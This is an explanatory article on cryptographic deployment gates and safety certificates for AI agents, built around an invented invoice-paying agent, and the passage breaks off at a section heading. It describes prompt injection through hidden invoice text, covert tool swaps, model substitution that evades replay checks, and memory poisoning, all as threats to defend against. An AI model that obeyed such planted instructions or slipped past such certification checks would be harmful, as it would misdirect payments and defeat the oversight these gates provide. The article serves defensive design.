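# Cryptographic Deployment Gates for AI Agents, and the Difference Between Voluntary and Enforced Safety Certification

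## What a deployment gate is and the cryptography it uses

A deployment gate is a check that blocks an AI agent from running or acting unless it meets stated conditions. An agent is an AI model together with the instructions, software, tools and permissions that let it act. In a cryptographic gate, the main condition is a valid safety certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular agent passed particular tests for a particular use. The cryptography is old and fairly ordinary, and phones have long used it to control which apps can open. Applying it to AI agents is newer, and the designs described below date from 2025 and 2026.

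### The invoice agent

In an invented example, a furniture wholesaler wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent consists of a language model, a page of written instructions, the software that connects the model to the company's systems, tools for reading the invoice mailbox and ordering bank transfers, and permission to pay up to €5,000 without asking anyone. Before the company puts the agent to work, testers send it forged invoices, duplicates of invoices it has already paid, and invoices with hidden text telling it to send the money to a different account. The certifier, the body that judges this evidence, finds the results good enough and signs a safety certificate. The certificate covers a manifest, which lists the agent's parts with a hash (a short fingerprint of a file) or a version number for each.

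The wholesaler runs the agent, which makes it the operator. When an employee tries to start the agent, the verifier, a piece of software on the company's computing platform, looks for the certificate and compares it with the agent. If everything matches, the agent starts. If the certificate is missing, forged, out of date or issued for another agent, the platform refuses to start it and a clerk has to handle the invoices. If somebody raises the payment limit to €50,000, the permissions file changes and its hash no longer matches the manifest. The platform then refuses the next attempt to start the agent, without anyone having to notice the change or decide whether the new limit is dangerous.

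*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a working design along these lines for business software. The gate approves an agent to start if it passes at least 95% of its simulated tests and blocks it if it passes less than 80%. For scores in between, an authorised person has to review the case first. The gate sits in the runtime, the layer of software underneath the application, so the application's own code cannot skip it. It applies in production but is off in staging and development, where programmers try things out, so it gives no protection if someone connects a development copy to a real system such as a bank account.

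### Hashes, signatures and the root key

A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one comma in the agent's instructions produces a completely different string. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists two properties that an approved function should have. It should be infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash, or to find two different inputs with the same hash.

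If matching pairs were easy to find, a dishonest developer could prepare two agents with the same hash, one harmless and one harmful, then get a certificate for the harmless one and ship the other. A hash of L bits gives about L/2 bits of protection against this, according to IEEE's overview *Cryptographic Hash Function*. For SHA-256, an attack would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, more than any existing computer can make.

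Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone does not show who vouched for a file. A digital signature provides that evidence. The certifier keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. To sign a certificate, it hashes the certificate and runs a signing function on the hash with the private key. The verifier hashes the certificate it received and checks that hash and the signature against the public key. The check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed that exact text. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a properly implemented signature authenticates the origin, protects integrity, and stops the signer from later denying the signature. A signature does not keep the content secret.

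Gates can apply the same cryptography to single actions. In an example from *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an agent asks to release a software feature it has finished. A central hub first requests signed statements from the automated testing service, the code review system and a security scanner. The testing service's statement contains the result (the tests passed, with a coverage figure of 94.2), an expiry time and an identifier for this one request, so the agent can't reuse an old approval for a new release. The hub checks each signature against the public key that the service registered in advance, and only then applies its policy. It also logs the signed statements so an auditor can recheck them later. Before allowing a payment, the wholesaler could similarly ask the warehouse system for a signed confirmation that the chairs arrived.

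This works only if the verifier has the right public keys. If the wholesaler's platform accepted any key labeled "certifier", a fraudster could make one. The usual solution is a chain of trust. Someone deliberately installs a single public key, the root, on the platform. The owner of the root's private key signs the public keys of approved certifiers, and the certifiers sign certificates. The verifier follows the signatures back from the certificate to the root and rejects the certificate if any link fails. New certifiers can join without anyone updating every platform. But a few private keys become very valuable. A thief with a certifier's private key can certify any agent, and the owner of the root decides who counts as a certifier.

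### Remote attestation

So far the wholesaler has checked its own agent on its own platform, and outsiders have to take its word for the result. Its bank may want stronger evidence before it accepts payment orders from a program. One form of evidence is remote attestation, a signed report from hardware stating which software it has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives a very similar example, in which a bank's system might refuse to transact with another system unless it knows that system is in a good state.

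Remote attestation divides the work into roles. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises the evidence against a policy, and a "relying party", here the bank, uses the result to make its decision. (In the wholesaler's own gate, one program both appraises and decides.) The evidence is built up in layers. Code in the machine's read-only memory measures the next program, the bootloader, usually by hashing it, before starting it. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system, which can then measure an application such as the agent. Each layer reports on the one above it because a program that had been tampered with could give a false report about itself.

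The bottom layer has to be something that the machine's owner cannot rewrite without being detected. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can serve as this layer. It is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, and from the machine's owner, and can attest to what that program is. Its reports depend on secret keys that the manufacturer builds into the chip. To forge a report, the owner would need to extract those keys from the silicon, which takes costly equipment and considerable skill, although attackers may look for easier methods. If the invoice agent ran in a TEE, the bank could demand a fresh report and compare its hashes with those in the certificate.

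### What a valid signature proves

Birkholz and colleagues qualify their description of systems in a good state with the phrase "for some value of 'good'", and certificates need the same qualification. A valid signature on the invoice agent's certificate proves that someone with the certifier's key issued it and that nobody has altered it since. The hashes in the manifest extend that assurance to the agent's files. The signature doesn't prove that the agent will refuse to pay a forged invoice. Evidence for that has to come from the tests. If the testers never thought of hidden text, the certificate is still valid, but the agent may send the money to a thief. Even an agent that has been tested well can fail. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* sets thresholds under which an agent that fails one simulated test in twenty is still approved, and a signature on that approval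 would still be valid.

Signed software can still be malicious, as has already happened with ordinary apps. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, a Mac on default settings runs an app from outside the App Store only if the developer has signed it with an Apple-issued certificate and Apple has notarised it, adding its own approval. *CrashStealer* (Paganini, 2026) describes malware that passed this check inside a signed app and then stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Jamf Threat Labs, a security research group, first spotted it in early May 2026. The app had a genuine developer certificate and a notarisation ticket. The file on the victim's Mac was the one the developer had signed, so the cryptography worked correctly, but Apple's earlier checks had not recognised the app as malicious. This single case does not show how often such failures happen.

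### Who signs

A signature check gives the same result whoever holds the signing key, so the value of a certificate depends heavily on who that is. In self-attestation, a developer or operator states that it meets a standard and nobody else checks. *A2AS* (2025), a security framework for agents, allows this. A company can inspect an agent, approve it, and sign a "behaviour certificate" with its own key. The framework then enforces the permissions in the certificate, for example by letting the agent read certain files but not write any. This helps a company restrain its own software, but it gives little assurance to a bank that has no particular reason to trust the company.

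In third-party certification, an outside body assesses the agent before it receives a signature. One example is AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. Schellman, an audit firm that works on these certifications with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, says the agent is tested against thousands of adversarial scenarios modelled on real incidents, and that its behaviour is tested again every quarter.

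A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a licence for high-risk AI. A system could be approved, approved with conditions (such as a human veto or more detailed logs) or denied, and an approved system would receive a signed certificate that other computers can read. The proposal compares this certificate to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate and to the approval of a medical device.

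### Legal duty and technical block

Discussions of certification often conflate whether the law requires a certificate with whether any infrastructure stops an agent that lacks one. Either can be true without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

AIUC-1 is voluntary and appears to be unenforced, since neither the Cloud Security Alliance nor Schellman mentions a platform that refuses to start an agent without the AIUC-1 trustmark. The alliance, an industry body that lists certified organisations in its public registry, expects the mark to make it easier for companies to judge a provider's agents, but buyers can ignore it.

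The law can require a certificate that nothing physically enforces. An aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate to fly legally, but its engines will start without one. The licence in *AI Deployment Authorisation* would work the same way in any hospital that had not built a licence check into its computers. The hospital could look up a system, see that the regulator had denied it permission, and still run it. The hospital would be deterred by the prospect of a penalty, which depends largely on whether anyone would detect the violation.

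The iPhone is the reverse case because it has a technical block that a private company chose to impose. All executable code on it must be signed with an Apple-issued certificate, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. Outside the EU, every app must also come from the App Store, after automated and human review, according to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*. Apple can change these rules. The wholesaler's gate is also a voluntary technical block, so it stops uncertified agents very effectively, but a manager under pressure can turn it off.

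Both technical and legal compulsion would apply in a hospital if its computers checked licences and refused to start any system without a valid one, and the law also prohibited running a system without one. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes the parts needed for this, but its scheme is not in force. If the invoice agent were under the same arrangement, an employee could no longer run it uncertified through forgetfulness, and a manager who disabled the check to run it would be breaking the law.

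### When the check itself breaks down

A gate also needs a rule for when the verifier crashes or cannot reach a server it depends on. A gate that fails closed refuses to let the agent start, while one that fails open lets it start. NIST defines a similar term, *fail secure*, as a way of stopping that keeps a system secure, and warns that the failure may still do damage elsewhere.

Operators disagree, for practical reasons, about whether a gate should block or allow requests when its checker fails. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, has admission control, which checks each request to start or change a program. By default, it rejects the request if an outside checking service fails. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* warns that this also blocks acceptable requests. It recommends that services which modify requests fail open, meaning that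 requests go through when the service is down, with a separate check on the final state. Gatekeeper, a policy checker for Kubernetes, fails open by default in version 3.17. While it is down, nothing enforces its rules, and a later audit is supposed to find any violations. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains one danger of blocking requests instead. If a cluster loses all its machines, it loses the checker too. Adding a machine requires the checker's approval, but the checker needs a machine to run on, so someone has to remove the check by hand.

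For the wholesaler, a gate that fails closed at the end of the month means late payments and clerks working through a pile of invoices. If it fails open, anyone who can crash the verifier can run any agent they like, and an audit the next morning finds the problem after the money has left the account. Failing closed seems better for an agent that can make payments, but the company might reasonably choose failing open for one that only sorts the mailbox.

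## What a safety certificate states and when it stops being valid

A verifier can compare an agent only with what the certifier wrote down, so the fields in the certificate decide which changes the gate can catch. An invented certificate for the wholesaler's invoice agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent, version 3.2, operated by the wholesaler, with the agent's public key |
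| Manifest hash | SHA-256: 9f3a…c27e (64 characters in full) |
| Permitted tools and actions | Read the invoice mailbox; order bank transfers of up to €5,000 without human approval |
| Tests passed | Invoice fraud test set, version 7, completed 12 November 2026; 392 of 400 cases handled correctly; hash of the full report |
| Permitted use | Paying invoices from the wholesaler's suppliers |
| Certifier | Name of the certifier and identifier of its signing key |
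| Issued | 1 December 2026, 09:00 |
| Expires | 2 December 2026, 09:00 |
| Revocation address | Online service where a verifier can ask whether the certifier has withdrawn the certificate |
| Signature | The certifier's signature over every field above |

The signature has to cover every field. If the certifier signed only the manifest hash, someone could change the expiry date or the payment limit and the signature would still be valid. To check the manifest hash, the verifier hashes each part of the agent, rebuilds the manifest and hashes it. The field for tools and actions repeats part of the manifest in a form that a bank employee can read. The certifier keeps the full test report because a fraudster could learn a lot from the eight failures in it. The certificate includes the report's hash so that nobody can replace the report with a more favorable one undetected.

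Hashes do little to enforce the permitted use. If the company starts sending its employees' expense claims to the same mailbox, every hash still matches because no file has changed, even though nobody tested the agent on expense claims. Someone at the company has to notice that the work has changed.

### Identity certificates and safety certificates

An identity certificate links a public key to a name, so that a bank can tell which agent sent a payment order and on whose behalf. Many agents lack even an identity certificate. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes people giving their own passwords to agents, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what. It also criticises long-lived API keys, which programs use as passwords with each other, because anyone who obtains one can use it.

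*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out NIST's principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes rise. The ten tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and require a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't yet meet every tenet.

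An agent could have all of these features and still pay forged invoices. The bank would know which agent sent the money and who launched it, which would help in a dispute, but would have no evidence of how the agent handles fraud. A safety certificate supplies that evidence, or at least a pointer to it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argued to NIST that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified findings about its behaviour, and that agents should need a safety credential before they act in sensitive settings. NIST's starting point is narrower. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, described the baseline as identifying agents, telling them apart from people and establishing who delegated a task to them.

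A driving licence identifies its holder and shows that they once passed a driving test, which may be why people confuse identification with certification. AGNTCY's *Identity*, which documents a framework for authenticating agents and the servers that supply their tools, compares agent credentials to driving licences as a form of identification. A hotel clerk checks a licence only for the name and photograph, while a car rental company also cares about the test.

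The two certificates have to refer to the same agent. A safety certificate isn't secret, so a fraudster could copy the invoice agent's certificate and send it to the bank with a payment order from a different program. The example therefore includes the agent's public key. The bank can send a random number and ask the agent to sign it with the matching private key, which the fraudster doesn't have.

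### What the manifest has to cover

The manifest should list every part that can change how the agent behaves. The largest is usually the model's weights, the numbers set during training that largely determine its replies. Someone with access to the weights could train the model a little further so that it approves any invoice from one supplier, and the altered file could have the same name and size. The system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, is tiny, but deleting the one-sentence instruction to ignore orders inside invoices could invalidate much of what the testers measured. The manifest should also include the agent software, which passes text between the model and the tools. A new version could skip the comparison with earlier payments even if the model stays the same.

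A certificate needs more than a name and version number to identify a tool. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), a preprint from a technology company, describes an attack in which someone replaces a tool's code but keeps its name and version. To detect this, Zhou hashes the source code. The operator can't do this for a closed-source tool, so Zhou instead hashes the tool's public description, which contains its name, version and request format. This is much weaker, since the supplier could rewrite the tool completely without changing the description.

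Zhou combines all the tools into one value, the skills manifest hash:

H = SHA-256(canonical({(idᵢ, versionᵢ, hᵢ, Pᵢ)}))

For each tool i, hᵢ is the hash of its code or description and Pᵢ is its permissions. "Canonical" means that the software first writes the list in a fixed order and format. Otherwise, the same tools in a different order would produce a different hash. The verifier recalculates H from the tools the agent currently has and grants access only if the result equals the value in the certificate.

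*GenAI Security* (Alvarez, 2026), a design document on a personal blog, proposes signing far more than this. Its rule is that nothing unsigned enters the model's context, the text the model reads before it replies. The wholesaler would struggle to follow that rule literally, because its invoice agent has to read e-mails from outsiders, many of whom sign nothing. A supplier's genuine signature also doesn't show that the chairs arrived.

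### One new tool

Suppose an employee gives the agent a third tool, which updates suppliers' bank details. The hashes of the model, the system prompt and the two old tools stay the same. But a forged e-mail that could have cost the company one payment of up to €5,000 before the change could now divert every later payment meant for a supplier, including those that clerks make by hand.

If the manifest covers the tool list, adding a third tool changes the list's hash, and the verifier rejects the agent. The wholesaler has to remove the tool or send the agent back to the testers, who now have a reason to test it with forged changes of bank details. An ordinary identity certificate would remain valid because the agent's name and key are the same.

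Zhou calls this problem silent capability escalation, and gives the example of a programming agent that adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, calls it "identity drift" when an agent's capabilities change but its level of trust stays the same. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), asked the public whether authorisation rules can change automatically when an agent gets access to new tools.

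The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity that depends on verifiable facts, such as the signature of the agent's current code and model. The system would recheck those facts whenever the agent performs a critical operation. The recheck would catch the new tool only if the tool list were one of those facts. Agents can discover tools while running, for example through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside services, and doing so changes neither the agent's program nor its model. Zhou makes this criticism of BAID, an earlier design that ties an agent's identity to its program.

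Zhou's verifier runs every time an agent asks to use a credential, such as a bank password, because a check at start-up would miss any tool the agent finds later. The verifier follows the signatures back to the root, recalculates the tool hash, compares the agent's trust level with the level the credential requires, and checks for a revocation. It refuses the request if any of these checks fails.

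### What existing formats contain

No common format yet contains everything in the invented certificate, but several contain parts of it.

| Format | What it covers | Who signs | Effect of adding a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A2AS* behaviour certificate | Permitted tools, files and other resources | The developer or the operator | The framework should block calls to the new tool |
| Zhou's capability-bound certificate | Model name and version, tools, limits on delegation, dates | Whoever is directly above the agent in a chain of trust | The agent loses its access |
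| OpenSSF model signature | The model's files | Usually the model's publisher | None |

A behaviour certificate works mostly as a set of limits. *A2AS* compares it to the access policies that companies write for Amazon's cloud, and enforces it inside the agent's source code by inspecting the details of each tool call and file request. If someone added the tool for bank details, the invoice agent could keep working within its old limits, which is less disruptive than shutting it down completely. But a list of permissions alone wouldn't reveal that someone had swapped the model for one that accepts more forged invoices, all under €5,000.

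Model signing can detect that swap if the operator has the model's files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a signing format that grew out of work with Sigstore, a project for signing software. The signing program hashes each of the model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A publisher can sign with its own long-lived key or by logging in to an online account. If it uses an account, Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts only minutes and records the signature in a public log. The signature can still be checked after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. NVIDIA began using this format to sign the models in its catalogue in 2025. A model signature shows that the wholesaler has the file that the publisher released, but it doesn't cover the wholesaler's prompt, tools or payment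 limit.

Zhou's certificate is the closest to the invented one, but none of its ten fields holds test results. It would show the bank that the agent still has the tools its issuer approved, but not whether anyone had tried to trick the agent. An operator could fairly easily add the hash of a test report, because Zhou's format extends X.509, the standard format for website certificates, which allows extra fields. The Trust Certificate in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, by contrast, is based on test scores.

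Zhou claims nine security properties for the full framework. The central one is capability binding, which means that an agent can't keep using its certificate after its tools change. Several others concern delegation. An agent can't give a sub-agent more trust than it has itself, chains of delegation have a maximum length, and two agents with low trust can't combine their certificates to reach something that requires high trust. The framework also protects its log of interactions against later alteration. These claims assume that an attacker can take over agents and control the network, but can't forge signatures or compromise the people and organisations above the agents. They therefore don't cover a dishonest manager at the wholesaler who has the authority to approve new tools.

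In Zhou's measurements, a basic check took 97 microseconds, so one machine could run about 10,000 of them a second. A more private version, which lets an agent prove facts about its certificate without revealing its full tool list to another company, took 13.8 milliseconds, about 140 times as long. In trials with 5 to 20 agents and real model calls, the framework added less than 0.02% overhead and detected seven attack scenarios in real time with no false alarms. The speed figures are plausible because a modern computer can hash a short list and check a few signatures quickly. The detection results are weaker evidence because Zhou designed both the framework and the attacks, and a real attacker would look for something the framework doesn't check.

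### Models behind a provider's API

Many companies don't have their model's files. If the wholesaler rents its model through an API, the agent exchanges text with the provider's servers, but the weights stay with the provider, so the wholesaler can't hash them. Zhou's certificate instead records the provider and the model's name and version. If the provider changes the weights but keeps these labels, the certificate still matches.

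The simplest substitute is a promise from the provider, ideally signed, that it will never change the model behind a given version number. The bank would then rely on the provider's honesty and internal controls as well as the certifier's. Remote attestation could give stronger proof of which model is running, if the provider's data centre has the hardware for it.

Zhou also proposes replay, which needs no special hardware. The system records the agent's inputs and outputs, and a verifier later runs some of the inputs through the declared model again and compares the results with the recorded outputs. If they differ by more than the certificate allows, the verifier flags the agent. The wholesaler could check its provider the same way, by saving the model's answers on the day of the tests and repeating the questions every week.

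Suppose a substitute model gives a detectably different answer in a fraction ε of cases. It passes n independent replay checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the verifier accepts a risk α of being fooled, n passes rule out any ε larger than 1 − α^(1/n), which is the bound Zhou gives. With α at 5%, ten passes cannot rule out a model that differs in up to 26% of cases. A hundred passes reduce this to 3%, and a thousand to 0.3%.

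Even 0.3% could be enough for a thief, because a substitute might match the certified model on every ordinary invoice and differ only on invoices from one supplier, which a random sample would rarely include. Even without a substitution, the same model can answer the same question slightly differently from one run to the next. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold spread in their consistency. The verifier has to tolerate larger differences for an inconsistent model, and a substitute's differences can fall within that tolerance.

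The problem also spreads between agents. If the invoice agent relies on a second agent to read scanned documents, and nobody can verify which model the second agent uses, nobody can verify the payment from end to end. Zhou proves a general version of this and recommends that agents in the middle of a chain use the most consistent models.

### Expiry and revocation

The invoice agent's certificate should expire even if nobody changes the agent, because fraudsters invent tricks that the November tests didn't include. Companies also forget about agents. Kantara's list of risks includes identities that remain after a company retires the agent, and dormant credentials that an attacker can exploit. Expiry deals with these cases without anyone having to remember them, and the verifier needs only a reliable clock.

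The certifier can revoke a certificate when a problem needs to be dealt with before the certificate expires. It adds the certificate to a list of withdrawn ones, which verifiers check at the revocation address. This only works if the verifier can reach the list and has an up-to-date copy.

Suppose verifiers don't check for revocation and rely on certificates that last 24 hours. Testers discover that an agent obeys hidden text in a new file format, and the certifier refuses to renew its certificate. The agent can still run until its current certificate expires, which could be anywhere from moments to almost 24 hours later. The average is 12 hours if the discovery is equally likely to come at any moment. An agent that pays out €100,000 a day at a steady rate would send about €50,000 in that time.

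A shorter life reduces this exposure but makes the agent more dependent on the certifier. Suppose all of a certifier's customers renew their 24-hour certificates only when they expire, with expiry times spread evenly. If the certifier's service failed for six hours, about a quarter of their agents would lose their certificates during the failure. With 90-day certificates, the share would be about 1 in 360. Operators can protect themselves by renewing early, but this lengthens the exposure because an agent's certificate then always has much of its life left.

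| Certificate life | Renewed | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Outage that every agent survives | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | at expiry | 90 days | 45 days | none | 4 |
| 24 hours | at expiry | 24 hours | 12 hours | none | 365 |
| 24 hours | every 12 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours | 730 |
| 1 hour | every 30 minutes | 1 hour | 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 17,520 |

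The third row looks like a reasonable compromise for most companies. Twelve hours gives the certifier's engineers time to repair a broken server, and the average exposure is only six hours longer than with renewal at expiry.

Checking for revocation before every payment would nearly eliminate the exposure, even with a 90-day certificate. But every payment would depend on the revocation service, and the company would again have to choose between failing open and failing closed. Verifiers often avoid this by storing the last answer. If they store it for an hour, an agent can keep running for up to an hour after its revocation, much as it could with a one-hour certificate.

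All these figures start from when somebody finds the fault, and finding it can take much longer than any delay in the table. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, describes incidents with agents that people took between 72 days and about four months to notice, notify others of or confirm. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, and a few incidents don't establish a typical delay. But if a fault stays hidden for 72 days, cutting the average exposure from 12 hours to 30 minutes shortens the total by less than 1%. The wholesaler would probably gain more from having a clerk review a sample of payments every week.

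A certifier can issue a new certificate every day without testing the agent every day. Renewal means signing the same test results again with new dates, which the certifier can do as long as it has no reason to withdraw them. Re-certification means testing the agent again, which might happen every three months, as it does under AIUC-1, or whenever the agent changes. The invented certificate gives the test date separately because the bank otherwise couldn't tell if a certificate issued this morning rested on tests from two years ago.

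The manifest also helps with revocation. If researchers find a serious fault in one version of a model, the certifier can search its stored manifests for that version and revoke the certificate of every agent that uses it.

### Which changes should void a certificate

The simplest rule is that any change to the manifest voids the certificate, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising a dangerous change as a minor one. The clearest drawback is that this delays security updates. If a programmer repairs a flaw in the agent software, its hash changes and the repaired agent needs a new certificate. Until that is issued, only the flawed version is certified, which gives the company a reason to keep running it. A certifier could shorten the wait for small repairs by running a short set of tests within hours, issuing a certificate valid for only a day or two, and completing the full set of tests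 before it expires.

Some changes only reduce what the agent can do. If the wholesaler lowers the payment limit to €2,000, an exact comparison of hashes fails, although the new limit is almost certainly safer. The certificate could treat €5,000 as a maximum and let the verifier accept any lower limit. Zhou uses a similar rule for delegation, where a sub-agent's limits may be equal to or tighter than those of the agent above it. The rule works less well for tools, because removing one can make the agent less safe. Without a tool that looks up past payments, for example, the agent might pay the same invoice twice.

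Zhou separates an agent's capabilities from its context. Capabilities are the model, tools and permissions, which rarely change and need fresh approval when they do. Context is the conversations, user instructions, stored preferences and memories, which change constantly. Leaving context out of the hash keeps certificates usable, but no field in Zhou's certificate covers the system prompt, so someone could delete the sentence about hidden instructions without voiding the certificate. A certificate for the invoice agent should treat the system prompt as a fixed part, like the software.

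An agent's memory is harder for a certificate to cover. Suppose the agent keeps notes on each supplier so that it doesn't have to ask the same questions every month, and a forged e-mail leads it to record that one supplier's invoices need no further checks. The files in the manifest haven't changed since testing, but the agent now behaves differently. Zhou discusses a similar attack, in which false information enters through a tool's output and spreads through the agent's reasoning. The attack succeeded in every undefended trial in the records Zhou cites. Zhou's log helps an investigator find where the false information entered, but only after the damage is done.

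Hashing the memory would void the certificate after almost every invoice, so the wholesaler would need another way to limit the damage. It could restrict the notes to fixed fields, such as a supplier's usual delivery time, and allow no free text. It could also erase the notes at each renewal, which would return the agent to the state the testers examined but make it less useful. The testers could also give the agent several months of realistic notes, including some false ones, before they start testing.

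If a certificate includes a hash of an agent's weights, it stops being valid when the agent learns by changing those weights, because each update produces a different model. The operator could let a separate copy learn and send that copy to the testers every month or so, while the certified version continues its work, such as paying invoices.

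## The tests behind a certificate and how much they show

When a change voids the invoice agent's certificate, the agent goes back to the testers, and the new certificate is only as reliable as their tests. The testers have to decide which situations to try, what counts as a pass and how many passes are enough. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, the June 2026 paper by Thanh Luong Tuan and Abhijit Sanyal, proposes answers to all three questions and includes a small experiment on the first.

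### From permissions to test cases

Tuan and Sanyal begin by defining what the agent is allowed to do. They call this its operational envelope, and it has five parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Π is the set of permitted actions, Σ the subjects the agent may reason about, Φ the safety rules that must hold on every run, Γ the regulations that apply, and Λ how independently the agent may act. At the lowest level, a person approves every action, and at the highest, the agent acts first and reports afterwards. For example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a suspicious transaction, file reports with the authorities or pass a case to a person, but it may not approve a loan. One of its safety rules is never to tell customers that it has reported them.

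The test cases come from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and business measures. For each regulation, an algorithm produces at least one case where the agent should apply the rule and one where it should catch a violation. If the rule contains a threshold, the algorithm adds cases just above and just below it, so the wholesaler's €5,000 limit would produce invoices for €4,999 and €5,001. The algorithm also produces questions about business figures and, for every permitted action, attacks such as attempts to persuade the agent to skip a check. A language model then judges whether each response passes.

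The gate then compares the pass rate with its two thresholds, 95% for outright approval and 80% to avoid rejection. Tuan and Sanyal say the gate and the software that would run the tests are proposed designs. They call the thresholds illustrative because nobody has compared them with the rate of real incidents.

The verdict depends only on the overall pass rate, so an agent that tells a customer about a report in two cases out of a hundred and passes everything else could be approved, even though the envelope's safety rules forbid this on every run. A certifier could avoid this by rejecting any agent that breaks a safety rule even once.

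### What the pilot tested

The pilot compared four ways of generating test cases and did not certify any agents. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, wrote sets of 30 scenarios for five fields: financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. Each method produced three sets per field, for a total of 1,800 scenarios. The researchers checked these against 125 regulatory requirements taken directly from the laws. They also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as a wrong legal threshold, and ran the faulty agents to see whether the tests exposed the faults.

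| What the model received | Requirements covered | Planted faults exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Five invented types of user, crossed with six kinds of situation | 33% | 53% |
| Unstructured extracts from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The main result is that coverage was 48.3% with the structured ontology and 33.1% with invented users, a method that resembles an existing commercial product. Because one of several comparisons may look significant by luck, researchers apply a correction that requires stronger evidence for each. The ontology's lead over invented users remained significant after this correction and appeared again when two other models wrote the tests. Its leads over the role alone and over the unstructured extracts did not remain significant. The pilot therefore gives good reason to avoid relying on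 invented users, but it provides little evidence that the ontology's structure helps coverage.

The fault-detection results are more worrying for a certifier, because tests from the structured ontology exposed only 40% of the planted faults, and detection did not differ significantly between the methods. An agent with a wrong legal threshold in its instructions could pass such tests. Larger sets would probably do better, since 30 scenarios are few for 25 requirements in each field. But the framework requires a certificate's tests to cover at least 95% of the applicable requirements, and the best method covered about half.

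No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate either. This is weak evidence about ordinary agents, because the researchers ran only agents with planted faults. The measurements also have weaknesses, which Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge. The same model wrote the tests in the main trial and judged all the results, and one author designed both the ontology and the checklist used to score it. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

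### How many passes are enough

An agent that passes every test can still fail in use. If an agent fails a fraction p of tasks, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 tests, this probability is 5% when p is about 1%. So an agent with no failures in 300 tests has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on its failure rate, and if it does 10,000 tasks a day, it could still fail about 100 times a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

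The invoice agent failed 8 of its 400 tests, or 2%, with an upper bound of about 3.6%. Every test was an attempted fraud, so these rates don't apply to ordinary invoices. If one invoice in 500 is fraudulent, 10,000 invoices contain 20 frauds, and even at a 3.6% failure rate the agent would pay fewer than one of them on average. That estimate no longer holds once a thief finds a trick that works, because the thief will keep using it.

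An agent can also reach a pass mark by luck. An agent whose true pass rate is 93% falls short of a 95% pass mark, but it has about a 29% chance of passing at least 95 of 100 cases. If the developer can try five times with fresh cases, the chance of passing at least once is about 82%.

| True pass rate | Reaches 95% in 100 tests | Reaches 95% at least once in five attempts of 100 tests | Reaches 95% in 1,000 tests |
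|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 26% | almost 0% |
| 93% | 29% | 82% | less than 1% |
| 95% | 62% | 99% | 54% |
| 97% | 92% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A ban on second attempts would exclude some good agents, since an agent with a true pass rate of 97% still fails the 100-case test about one time in twelve. Longer tests are a better solution. With 1,000 cases, an agent with a true pass rate of 93% has only about a 3% chance of passing the test, even with five attempts. The certifier should also count every attempt. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for checking the evidence behind agent evaluations, requires testers to commit to a set of records so that omissions can be detected. In a trial on 30 transactions, it distinguished complete evidence from evidence with gaps. If a developer had to register each attempt before starting it, the certifier could see if four results were missing.

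All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Testers may learn little more from three hundred versions of the same forged invoice, with different names and amounts, than from one, because an agent that misses the forgery in one version will probably miss it in the others.

### When the tests don't match the job

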